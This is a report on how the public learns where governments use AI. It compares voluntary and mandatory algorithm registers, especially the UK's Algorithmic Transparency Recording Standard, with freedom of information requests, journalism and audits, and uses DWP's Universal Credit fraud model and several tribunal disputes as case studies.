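# Finding out where AI is used: public registers compared with information requests, journalism and audits

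## Two ways of learning where AI is used

Public bodies and companies use AI systems to sort job applications, pick benefit claims for fraud checks, match faces and answer letters, often without telling the people concerned. Outsiders learn of these systems in two main ways. Either the organisation publishes a list of what it uses, which most governments call a register and the United States calls an inventory, or outsiders investigate through freedom of information requests, reporting, leaks or audits. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a survey for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) call publication on a government's own initiative "supply-driven" transparency, and answers to requests and court orders "demand-driven" transparency. They regard the two as complementary, but each can fail in different ways.

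### What counts as a deployed system

A system is deployed while an organisation relies on its output in real work. This includes pilots on live cases, but not prototypes that engineers run on old records or systems the organisation has retired.

What counts as AI is harder to settle. The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce an output. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include expert systems in that definition but cite linear and logistic regression as falling outside it. A fraud score may be just a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about a person into a probability. An agency could therefore list a chatbot and leave out the score it uses to decide whom to investigate. In 2021,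 Maya Murad proposed a wider unit, the whole decision-making system, whatever technique it contains. This suits anyone who wants to know where automated judgement affects people.

Outsiders miss these systems partly because there is no visible sign when an office starts using one. A claimant who gets a letter from an office has no reason to suspect that a model was involved. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme, in a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), describes adoption as a build-up of small choices about procurement, suppliers' platforms and office software. Managers may not know either, and an organisation cannot register AI use it is unaware of. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) describes "shadow AI", where staff use personal chatbot accounts for work without approval.

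Other omissions are deliberate. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024), a companion volume of recommendations for GPAI, lists many reasons why governments under-report. Often no law requires an entry and nobody punishes its absence. Contracts protect suppliers' secrets. Some officials fear that an entry would provoke a public backlash or expose questionable practices.

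### Asking for documents

UNESCO counted 114 countries and territories that guarantee access to public information. The details differ, but the United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act 2000 follows the usual steps.

Anyone may write to a public body and describe the information they want, without giving a reason. Officials then search their records, but they need not create new information. They may refuse if the search would cost more than £600 for a central department or £450 for most other bodies. A request for every document about algorithms will probably exceed that limit. To stay under it, a requester can ask for the impact assessment of a single system, but they need to know the system's name.

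Officials normally have 20 working days to reply. They may withhold information covered by an exemption, a legal ground for refusal such as law enforcement or commercial interests. For AI systems, they can also cite exploitation risk, the danger that people will use the information to cheat or attack the system. Many exemptions require a public interest test, in which officials weigh the benefits of disclosure against its harm. Under the British Act, they must disclose unless the case for secrecy is stronger. For example, a list of the risk factors in a fraud model might help a fraudster avoid them, but it would also let claimants see whether nationality is one of them. Officials may also "neither confirm nor deny" that they hold the information, in which case someone asking whether a system exists does not find out.

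After a refusal, the requester can ask for an internal review, in which the same body reconsiders its answer. The requester can then complain to the regulator, in Britain the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal the regulator's decision to a tribunal and, on points of law, to the higher courts. The United States has no regulator with that power, so a requester who loses an administrative appeal has to sue in federal court.

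Regulators and courts have reached very different decisions on requests for source code. In Catalonia, a teacher asked for the code of the program that chose the members of university entrance examination boards, and the government's computing centre refused. The regional access commission ordered disclosure in 2017, reasoning that code is a language like any other and that the people involved had an interest in checking that the program treated them equally. In El Salvador, a citizen asked in 2019 for the code of systems at the Ministry of Health. In response, the access institute ordered that 49 of the ministry's computer systems stay secret for seven years. Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, requested the code of BOSCO, a government program that electricity companies use to decide who qualifies for a discount. A national court issued the third refusal in April 2024, but Spain's Supreme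 Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. The teacher and Civio were using the law to learn more about programs they already knew existed, which is easier than using it to find unknown ones.

### Looking without a right to documents

Most freedom of information laws do not cover private companies, and public bodies can delay their responses. Journalists work from the records a deployment leaves, such as tenders, suppliers' sales material, job advertisements, court files and letters sent to claimants. Insiders also leak documents or explain them. Nobody has to answer a reporter's questions, so the work is slow and more likely to uncover systems that have harmed someone or troubled an employee.

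In practice, reporters combine methods. GPAI's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a later edition of Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena's survey, gives the example of a model that Spain's Social Security has used since 2018 to manage sick leave. Jiménez Arandia and Méndez investigated it using material from an information request and interviews with people who had access to the algorithm. In 2023, they still could not establish exactly how it worked or whether it was effective.

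An outside auditor tests the system itself by varying one characteristic of the input at a time and comparing the outputs. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did something close to this in *Gender Shades* (2018), when they ran photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians through three companies' face-analysis products. The products misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. This method requires a system that outsiders can access. A fraud score runs on an agency's own servers, so auditors need its code or records, which they can get only through a request, a leak, the agency's consent or the legal powers of an official audit office.

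### Publishing a list

Public registers start from a duty to report AI use, which is stronger in some countries than in others. The American inventory is based on a 2020 presidential order and the British register on administrative policy, while public bodies in Chile take part voluntarily.

Someone then has to decide which systems the register covers. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen found that both covered mostly uncontentious office uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The next decision is what information each entry should include. French guidance from 2021, summarised in the Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers*, proposed four groups of fields: the agency responsible, how the algorithm fits into the decision, the decision's impact,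 and the technical workings.

Publication can mean a searchable website or a PDF file, and somebody has to keep it online. Colombia's dashboard of AI projects has been inaccessible since May 2023 because the government did not renew a software licence.

Registers differ most in their sanctions. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares the British register, where a missing entry carries no penalty and does not prevent deployment, with China's filing system for companies. A Chinese provider that fails to file may be unable to launch its service, and can face a forced takedown or a fine.

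### Four measures

A register can be compared with what outsiders find on four measures. Coverage is the share of systems in use that a list contains. Discovery delay is the time between a system's first use and when the public first learns of it. Depth is how much is disclosed, from just a name to code, data and error rates. Checkability is whether anyone other than the system's user can test the disclosure.

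A hypothetical benefits agency runs 20 AI systems. It has registered 8, and reporters have exposed 3 others. The register therefore covers 40% of the systems, and the public knows of 11, or 55%, leaving 9 unknown. Outsiders can't calculate these figures because they don't know the total. To them, the register seemed complete before the reporters published, and now seems to cover 73% (8 of the 11 known systems).

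An auditor with access to the agency's files could better estimate the register's coverage. If the auditor drew 10 systems at random and found 4 of them on the register, 40% would be a fair estimate. The reporters' discoveries are not a random sample, since reporters have little reason to expose what the agency has already listed. A percentage also counts every system equally. If the 8 entries are chatbots and mail sorters and the 3 exposed systems score people for fraud, a coverage figure of 40% makes the register look more informative than it is.

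Suppose the 3 exposed systems started in 2017, 2019 and 2021, and the stories all ran in 2023. The delays are six, four and two years, an average of four. That average probably understates the typical delay because it leaves out the 9 unknown systems, whose delays are still growing.

A more detailed entry is also not necessarily easier to check. In a long entry, the agency might report an error rate of 3% and promise that a caseworker reviews every flagged claim, but nobody outside the agency can test either statement without records. A one-line entry for a public chatbot gives almost no detail, yet anyone can check it by trying the chatbot.

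### How common registers are, and what they contain

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found 69 active repositories of public algorithms worldwide in May 2024, and 75 in a later edition. Of the 69, 37 were in the United States, largely because each federal agency keeps its own list. The counts include some catalogues that universities and campaigners compiled, so not every repository is a register written by those who use the systems. According to Peljto and colleagues, Pénicaud counted 34 registers in the European Union in *Making Algorithm Registers Work for Meaningful Transparency* (2025).

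In the OECD's survey, which covers 2023 and 2024 and does not include the United States or Germany, 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government and 6 had an open register. Adams and colleagues assessed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that 18% require disclosure of government algorithms, the lowest figure for any policy they measured, while 58% had some general framework on AI transparency. They also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had deployed AI that their index classes as an unacceptable risk, more than half of it mass biometric surveillance. That is more than the number of countries that require disclosure, which is about 24.

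*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) is the fullest study of what the registers contain. Das and Guha gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries from national registers and two international catalogues, and matched the entry forms to 23 common fields. (They report 17 sources, though their 120 pairwise comparisons correspond to 16.) Every source recorded a system's name and the organisation responsible, and nearly all recorded the type of technology. Most had no fields for the facts that a person harmed by a system would look for first. Only the American inventory had a field for how to appeal, while two sources had fields for risks, two for the legal basis and two for external evaluation.

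Registers often leave fields empty. The American inventory had the broadest form, with 21 of the 23 fields, but the lowest average completion, 54.9%. Argentina filled in every field, but its form had only five. An average American record therefore has eleven or twelve completed fields, more than twice as many as an Argentine one, so the completion rate alone is a poor guide to how detailed a record is.

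Das and Guha's records also show why the length of a register is a poor measure of coverage. Of the records that gave a stage, only 49.5% were for systems in operation. Most of the rest were for systems in development or on trial. When two sources covered the same country, they often listed different systems. Norway's own list contained 48 of the 65 Norwegian records in a European catalogue, while the Dutch register contained only 9 of that catalogue's 168 Dutch records. Part of the gap is due to different definitions and to failures to match records of the same system, and Das and Guha warn against treating any of these lists as a census.

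### Three claims

Some campaigners argue that registers must come first, because nobody can ask about a system they do not know exists. La Marea's *Un registro de algoritmos, el primer paso para una IA transparente* (2025) reports that IA Ciudadana, a Spanish coalition, called for a compulsory national register in March 2025. Pénicaud, whose report the coalition published, also recommends central, mandatory registration, including for systems still in development. The campaigners' premise is a little too strong, because a requester can ask an agency for a list of its automated tools without naming any of them, and reporters do find systems that nobody has announced. Their claim depends on whether a legal duty produces fuller lists than such requests and reporting do.

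Critics of registers reply that self-written lists hide what matters. Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater" and regard the choice of what to leave out as political. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, writing about the AI Act, warn that providers can manipulate disclosure when they control what others can see. If they are right, the public also needs adversarial discovery, meaning searches by people whom the agency does not control. That goes further than the criticism itself, and Civio took this step when it went to court over BOSCO. Civio was also the first to publish the article on IA Ciudadana's proposal, so one organisation can accommodate both positions. Agencies can evade searches by reclassifying a system, keeping no record or delaying their answer.

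A third position is that sensitive facts should go to a regulator in confidence. The European Union's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section. China's internet regulator goes further by requiring companies to submit security assessments and, for large models, lists of blocked keywords and test sets, while the public sees little more than the algorithm's name, type, owner and purpose. Arriagada and Garrido suggest a milder form for bodies such as audit agencies, which fear that the people they inspect will learn to outwit the system. These bodies would disclose that an automated process exists but withhold its parameters, so outsiders would at least know what to ask about. Under full confidentiality, only the regulator can check what companies submit, and Pi and colleagues are unsure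 whether the Chinese authorities can verify the detailed submissions they demand.

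## The United Kingdom's register of government algorithms

British public bodies describe their algorithms on GOV.UK, the government's website, with one page for each tool. They fill in a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which the government introduced in November 2021 and made mandatory for departments in February 2024. A department can disclose that a tool exists without revealing how it works, which is close to what Arriagada and Garrido suggest for audit agencies.

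### Which bodies and tools the rules cover

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to all departments, including the tax authority, HMRC. It also applies to arm's-length bodies (agencies that work at some distance from ministers) if they provide public services or routinely deal with the public. It excludes bodies not covered by the Freedom of Information Act, including the intelligence agencies. Councils and police forces may publish records voluntarily.

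A tool is in scope if it significantly influences decisions that affect members of the public, or if it interacts with them directly. Scoring or sorting cases counts as influence even when a person makes the final decision. The policy covers statistical models as well as AI, so a department can't leave out a fraud score just because it uses logistic regression. Tools come into scope once they are being trialled.

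The same technology can be in or out of scope depending on how it is used. Face recognition is in scope when it checks a passport applicant's photograph, but not when it unlocks an official's phone. Software that turns handwriting into text is in scope for application forms, because it may work badly on some people's writing, but not for archives. The policy also excludes models that inform general planning, and officials' ad hoc use of assistants such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. An official who asked Copilot to assess a claimant's file would be using it to influence a decision, but the department might not know about it.

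### What a record contains and who approves it

The first part of a record is a short description for general readers. The second covers the team responsible, any supplier, the expected benefits, human review, appeals, the model, its data and its risks. According to the UK government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), officials need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

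Each department appoints one official to find its in-scope tools and oversee the records. The person leading on a record gathers the facts from colleagues and suppliers, then gets the draft cleared, which can involve legal, ethics, communications and senior staff. The department using a tool therefore makes the first judgement about whether it is in scope and what to withhold. A central team, now in the Government Digital Service (GDS), comments on drafts and uploads the finished records. Each record gives the job title of a senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the tool. The guidance warns that a record may attract press attention, especially if the public has not heard of the tool before.

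No Act of Parliament requires government teams to publish these records. Ian Murray, a technology minister, called the standard a policy mandate in a parliamentary answer in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). He said that a team seeking money for an in-scope tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This gives the centre of government some leverage over new projects, but little over a tool that a department built years ago and can run from its existing budget. A team could also make the commitment, receive the money and then fail to publish.

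In June 2023 Baroness Neville-Rolfe had explained that the government did not want a legal duty because writing the standard into law so early might make it hard to keep up with the technology (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The following March, a group of charities, unions and academics asked for a duty anyway in a letter to the technology secretary (Public Law Project, *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty*, 2024). They wanted to amend a data protection bill then before Parliament, but the bill fell when the 2024 election was called. Neville-Rolfe's objection seems to be more about how to draft a law than whether to have one, since an Act could impose the duty and leave the form of the records to guidance.

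### From six records to 136

The voluntary scheme had produced only six records by June 2023 and seven by March 2024. The seventh, for a Cabinet Office tool that reviews digital files, was the first since 2022. Neither the Home Office nor the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, had ever submitted one.

The mandate did not change this at first. The government began with 16 ministerial departments and HMRC, and Jones, writing for the Legal Action Group, noted that it missed a deadline of 31 July 2024. In November 2024, the Guardian found that no department had registered a tool since the mandate. The next month, the government published the scope policy and announced new records. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them less than a year old, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across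 government* (2025). The timing suggests that publicity helped, though departments had also been waiting for agreed rules on what they could leave out.

By April 2026 the register held 125 records, 12 of them from DWP (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The latest count, in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, is 136 records from 73 public bodies. The records were collected from GOV.UK, and the page is undated but was online by August 2026. Tesseract attributes only six records to DWP, half of Trendall's figure, so its breakdown by department may be less reliable than its total. Ministers have also given Parliament inconsistent figures, "over 70" records in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Public Sector*) and "over 36" that November (Parallel Parliament, 2025, a separate page also titled *Public Sector*).

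The records vary widely in importance. One describes the supercomputer that the Met Office uses for weather forecasts, and another describes a tool that suggests guidance to British nationals abroad. The register also includes tools that some people might object to, such as the risk rating that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency uses to choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit.

In December 2025 the government announced that it had met a registration target. According to the Government Digital Service's roadmap, departments had registered every in-scope tool that they had identified by March 2025. This is well short of full coverage. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, such as the prison service and the driving agencies, and any tool that a department first used or noticed after March 2025. Because departments identified the tools themselves, a department that had overlooked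 half its tools could still have met the target.

GDS nevertheless writes in the roadmap that the records give "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Two months later, Murray told Parliament that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. Neville-Rolfe had conceded in 2023 that the government had no comprehensive view of the automated tools in use. Some of those tools are legitimately outside the register's scope, but its coverage remains unknown.

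According to the same roadmap, GDS evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increase public understanding and trust. GDS does not appear to have published the results. It describes the evaluation as an analysis of published records, which could show whether the records are clear. GDS would have to ask people to find out whether the records make them trust the government more.

### The campaigners' list

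The Public Law Project, a legal charity, started its own database before the mandate. The database launched in February 2023 with 41 automated tools and had 55 by October, according to *The Tracking Automated Government register* (Public Law Project, 2023). Entries include an assessment of whether the tool might affect some groups more than others.

Public Law Project found most of these tools through laborious research, including freedom of information requests, according to its *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*. Its researchers can also use subject access requests, in which a person asks an organisation for the data it holds about them. But a researcher first has to find someone the tool has affected and get their consent, and the answer covers only that person's case, according to Counsel's *Automated state decision making*. The charity says its list is only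 a small part of what public authorities use.

There appears to be no published count of the tools on both lists. The official register had seven government records in March 2024, one per tool, so at most seven of the charity's 55 tools could have been on it, and at least 48 (87%) were missing. Some of the missing tools may have been outside the standard's scope, but the charity named DWP and the Home Office as departments with in-scope tools and no records.

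The official register is now more than twice as long as the charity's list was in 2023, but it may not include all the tools on that list, because most of the new records could be for tools the charity never looked for. The campaign had some effect on what departments registered. In a 2024 Guardian article reposted by Mach, an administrator of the welfare advice forum rightsnet, officials promised to name tools that campaigners had challenged. The article mentioned tools for detecting sham marriages and benefit fraud.

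### The record for the Universal Credit advances model

The best-known of these is a DWP fraud model. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Fraudsters exploited online applications after DWP introduced them. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims over 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. DWP began using a machine learning model against this fraud in 2021.

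The model uses data from an incoming claim to estimate the probability that the request for an advance is fraudulent. If the risk is high, the request goes to an employee, who approves or declines it. DWP also sends employees some other requests as a control group, and does not tell them the score or that a model made the referral. This should stop employees from deferring to the model, but it also means a claimant could not learn of the model by asking the person handling the case. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* puts the number of people profiled at around one million a year.

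The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mentioned its Universal Credit advances model in an annual report before adding it to the register. At that point, DWP withheld the results of its fairness analysis, arguing that they would help fraudsters understand how the model worked, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. In April 2025, a minister who was asked about the missing record replied that officials were still finalising DWP's entries (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). DWP published the record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025, more than four years after the model came into use.

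Of its 51 fields, 17 contain only the words "Withheld under FOI Act - S31". Section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act protects law enforcement, including the prevention of crime. DWP withheld eight of the nine fields on the data it used to develop the model, along with the system's architecture, the scale of its use, and the model's type, name and version number. DWP does disclose that it built the model without a supplier, that the model is a binary classifier (it sorts requests into high risk and not high risk), and how the human review works. On risks, it gives only its own conclusion that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment.

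The record links to a more informative document, a fairness assessment that DWP had published in July 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and uses two ratios to measure each group against a comparison group. The first compares how likely the model was to refer their requests, and the second compares how likely those referrals were to be correct, meaning that an employee then declined the advance. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

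| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

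The figure of 49.24 matters less than its size suggests, because people over 65 can rarely claim Universal Credit and made up 0.1% of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to dismiss. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and was right less often when it did. It referred requests from non-UK nationals more than twice as often as those from UK nationals. Its referrals were about as accurate for both groups, so it also mistakenly referred more than twice the share of non-UK nationals' requests. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

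DWP's test of fairness is odd, though. A result passes if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. Couples pass because the model referred them slightly less often than single claimants and those referrals were less often correct. But they were correct only about a quarter as often, which suggests that the model referred far too many couples. On a stricter test that required referrals to be equally accurate for every group, couples would fail and non-UK nationals would pass. Outsiders can dispute the test only because DWP published the ratios.

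DWP could test for differences by age but not by race, sex or any other characteristic protected by equality law, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

The headline measure of accuracy is also incomplete. DWP found that requests the model marked as high risk were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample, but did not give either rate. About 97 of every 100 people referred were innocent if 1% of the sample was fraudulent, but only 42 were if the figure was 20%. DWP's description of the sample is also confusing, because it says the sample combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been high-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded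 2, so DWP presumably means that it sampled the same fraction of each group.

DWP's permanent secretary, Peter Schofield, disclosed figures on the model's results in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee on 17 December 2025, the day after the record appeared. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), the model had led to about 7,000 rejected requests in three years and had directly saved less than £5 million. In the record, DWP had credited the model with contributing to "more than halving" the estimated scale of advances fraud. The two statements are compatible, since Schofield attributed most of the improvement to DWP's controls as a whole, but the record gives a much more flattering impression of the model. An outsider could work out how often the model was right by comparing the 7,000 rejections with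 the number of referrals, but the number of referrals would belong in the field on scale of use, which DWP withheld.

Trendall reported that DWP would describe the retraining in an effectiveness assessment during 2026. In July, Schofield wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment. The committee published the letter in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

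### Exemptions without a right of complaint

The register's exemptions come from freedom of information law. Officials should decide what to publish by imagining that someone has requested the complete record. If they would release all of it, they should publish all of it. If they would withhold some details, they should remove those or describe them less precisely. If they would neither confirm nor deny that the tool exists, they should publish nothing, though the UK government expects this to be rare.

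The government argues that information is just as sensitive whether officials volunteer it or someone asks for it, and that departments already know how to apply these exemptions. There is also a real risk that people could use published details of fraud models to exploit them. The policy is fairly strict about commercial secrets, and tells departments that suppliers who want to sell tools for use on the public should accept this level of openness. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, adds that officials are still studying how to balance openness against cyber threats.

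The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters is strong for the model's inputs and thresholds, but it is hard to see how it applies to a version number or to whether the data are text, images or tables. The policy also advises departments to give a vaguer answer, where they can, instead of none. DWP published its fairness results in 2025, despite having claimed earlier that they would help fraudsters.

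Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project objects that the government adopted the exemptions from freedom of information law without the means of challenging them. A requester can take a refusal to the Information Commissioner, but a reader who thinks DWP was wrong to withhold 17 fields has no equivalent route through the register. Departments therefore risk "marking their own homework", as she told Trendall. Section 31 also requires a public interest test, but DWP's record does not show how it weighed the arguments.

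Anyone can request the withheld fields under the Freedom of Information Act, with the usual rights of complaint if the request is refused. This is slow and the requester has to do the work, but it is possible for any record with visible gaps. It helps much less when a department has withheld an entire record or has not written one, because the public has no entry to ask about. A requester can instead ask which tools a department intends to register, though DWP's list of planned entries became the subject of a separate dispute.

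## Requests about benefit and tax algorithms in the United Kingdom

In January 2025, when DWP had no entries on the register, someone asked it which AI tools it planned to add. DWP refused, and the requester complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose *Decision notice* (2025) describes the dispute. Three other people appealed to the First-tier Tribunal in disputes over benefit and tax algorithms: *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) and *Lotz v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026).

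| Request | Date | First ground for refusal | Final decision | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurfurt: assessments of DWP's fraud analytics | April 2022 | Law enforcement | March 2026 | 47 months | Appeal failed, after partial releases |
| Elsbury: HMRC's use of language models | December 2023 | Tax collection | August 2025 | 20 months | HMRC had to say whether it held the information |
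| Lotz: selection for the move to Universal Credit | October 2024 | Already public | July 2026 | 21 months | DWP held more, but release would cost too much |
| DWP's planned register entries | January 2025 | Due for later publication | September 2025 | 8 months | DWP had to disclose the list |

### The list of planned entries

In January 2025, the requester asked DWP for the list of tools, any document giving a timetable for publishing their records, and any assessment of why the department had not complied with the register's rules. DWP replied that it held the list but neither of the other documents, so it apparently had no written timetable for complying a year after the government made the register mandatory.

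DWP withheld the list under section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that a public body already intends to publish. The body need not have fixed a date, but the delay must be reasonable and the public interest test applies. DWP argued that it could choose when to publish, that each record had to pass internal checks, and that an early release might mislead people. It also said that some tools were only proofs of concept and might never be used. DWP conceded that this last argument was irrelevant when the Commissioner pointed out that the request covered only tools it planned to register.

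The Commissioner accepted that DWP meant to publish the records, but the internal checks applied to full records and the requester had asked only for names. Some of the tools were already in use or close to tender, and DWP was going to publish their records gradually over an undefined period. On 24 September 2025 the Commissioner gave DWP 30 days to disclose the list. The order left out one tool, which matches medical information for a disability benefit, because its record had appeared on 10 February. DWP had forgotten to mention that record when it replied to the requester 17 days later.

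The register helped this requester even though it was nearly empty, because the mandate had forced DWP to start a list of its AI tools. Without the mandate, DWP might have replied that it had no such list and did not have to create one. The list covered only tools that DWP itself had judged to be in scope.

### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

On 5 April 2022 Hurfurt asked DWP for the current data protection impact assessments on profiling, machine learning or AI in its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, which looks for benefit fraud. These assessments describe how an organisation will use personal data, the risks to the people concerned and the safeguards. DWP had five that fell within the request, but a month later it refused to release any of them, citing section 31, the law enforcement exemption it later used to withhold parts of its register record.

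One of the Commissioner's caseworkers then visited DWP to read the assessments and discuss how to redact them, and DWP released redacted copies in February 2023. The next month, the Commissioner ruled that DWP could keep the rest secret. Hurfurt appealed, and the tribunal heard the case over two days in May 2024. After a DWP witness agreed under questioning that risks to people's data were different from threats to DWP's computer systems, DWP's lawyer announced on the second morning that the department would release more about the risks to people's data.

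One of the five assessments covers what the tribunal calls the "Universal Advances Fraud Risk Model", which is apparently the Universal Credit advances model. DWP has now released most of that assessment. Hurfurt received the first redacted copy almost three years before the model appeared on the register.

The tribunal had to decide whether DWP could withhold the remaining information. The section 31 test has three steps. First, the harm must concern the prevention or detection of crime. Second, there must be a causal link between disclosure and a harm that is real and of some substance. Third, the harm must be probable enough. Either disclosure "would" cause harm, which means harm is more likely than not, or it "would be likely to", which requires only a real and significant risk. If the information passes all three steps, the public interest test follows, and a more probable harm weighs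 more heavily in favour of secrecy.

DWP offered little open evidence that fraudsters use this kind of information. It gave the tribunal press reports of two large frauds. In one, seven people made claims with stolen and hijacked identities. In the other, five people used fake documents to make false claims worth £53.9 million between October 2016 and May 2021. When DWP rejected a claim, this second group tried again until one succeeded. The tribunal noted that nothing suggested either group had used DWP's data or known how DWP processed it.

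The second case still has some bearing on exploitation risk, because the group learned by trial and error what would get through. This suggests that large-scale fraudsters can manage without official documents, but also that a document explaining why claims fail would have saved the group some effort. Neither point shows how much harm disclosing the particular passages that DWP had blacked out would do.

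DWP's witnesses could not supply the missing evidence. Christine Caine said that criminals exchanged information to defraud the department, but she did not know whether this included anything about DWP's systems that was not already public. Another team was responsible for that. Mr Boundy, formerly DWP's head of advanced analytics, also had limited knowledge of specific examples. The tribunal decided not to give DWP's opinion any significant weight, although tribunals often defer to a public body's expertise in matters such as national security.

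It nevertheless found that the exemption applied to everything still in dispute. It relied mainly on common sense, reasoning that a fraudster who learns which benefits DWP is watching will move to another, just as a thief will avoid streets covered by cameras. It also accepted the "mosaic" argument, that criminals can combine harmless-looking facts from several sources. On this reasoning, even the date of an assessment could help them, because the date and subject together might reveal the state of a project and its software. However, DWP had released one of the five assessments with its date included.

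The comparison with cameras is a good reason to hide which claims DWP checks most closely. The mosaic argument is harder to limit, since almost any fact could help someone who already has the others. The tribunal did set one limit when DWP warned that releasing these assessments would encourage requests for similar ones. It answered that officials should assess the risk of later requests when they arrive. A register of what DWP has released under the Act would help it make that assessment, but DWP doesn't keep one.

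An outsider can't fully judge the tribunal's reasoning, because part of it is secret. The panel heard some evidence without Hurfurt present, including references to intelligence, and put some of its conclusions in a closed decision. Hurfurt had accepted from the start that DWP could withhold details of cyber security, but he had to argue about the other withheld passages without ever having seen them.

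The First-tier Tribunal also criticised the assessments themselves. It thought that much of their content should not have been there. Officials had used them as general risk assessments and had mixed up dangers to claimants' data with dangers to DWP's systems. Separating the two would have left text too broken to make sense, so the tribunal did not order DWP to try. The poor drafting therefore helped DWP, though the tribunal did not suggest that this was deliberate. DWP also argued that officials would write less in future if they expected disclosure. The tribunal thought it would be wrong for officials to write less to avoid accountability.

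In weighing the public interest, the tribunal found that DWP's published explanation of how it uses personal data was confusing, which strengthened the case for disclosure. But most of the withheld text was not about AI, automated decisions or bias, so releasing it would have taught the public little about them. This is probably the best argument for the outcome. The tribunal also said that DWP did not process data by reference to characteristics protected by equality law. That is less reassuring, because a model can treat age groups differently without being given anyone's age, and DWP's own fairness assessment later found large differences by age in the advances model's referrals.

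The tribunal could not have relied on that assessment anyway, because it had to weigh the public interest as it stood on 5 May 2022, when DWP first replied. The rule stops a public body from gaining an advantage by answering late, but in a case this long it also excludes much of what people have learned since. The tribunal dismissed the appeal on 3 March 2026, 21 months after the hearing. The judge apologised for the delay, which she attributed to a long illness and other judicial duties.

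### HMRC and the letters that looked machine-written

Elsbury, by contrast, did not know whether there was a system at all. He runs a business specialising in tax relief for research and development (R&D), which reduces a company's tax bill or pays it a credit. Clients and advisers had shown him letters from HMRC with American spellings, long dashes and arguments that did not fit the facts of the claim. He suspected that officials were writing them with a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of his worries was that staff might be pasting R&D claims, which describe inventions that companies want to keep confidential, into outside services.

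On 14 December 2023 he asked HMRC how its R&D compliance team used such models, who supplied them, how it protected taxpayers' data and what it planned next. HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because doing so would harm tax collection. He asked for an internal review, and 15 weeks later HMRC gave the same answer. In September 2024, HMRC told the Commissioner that both replies had been wrong and that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding the information.

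The ICO supported HMRC in November 2024, reasoning that fraudsters would be less confident of success if they did not know what HMRC held. That argument would make sense if the information were still secret, but HMRC had already revealed it twice. The tribunal compared HMRC's change of position to forcing a genie back into a bottle.

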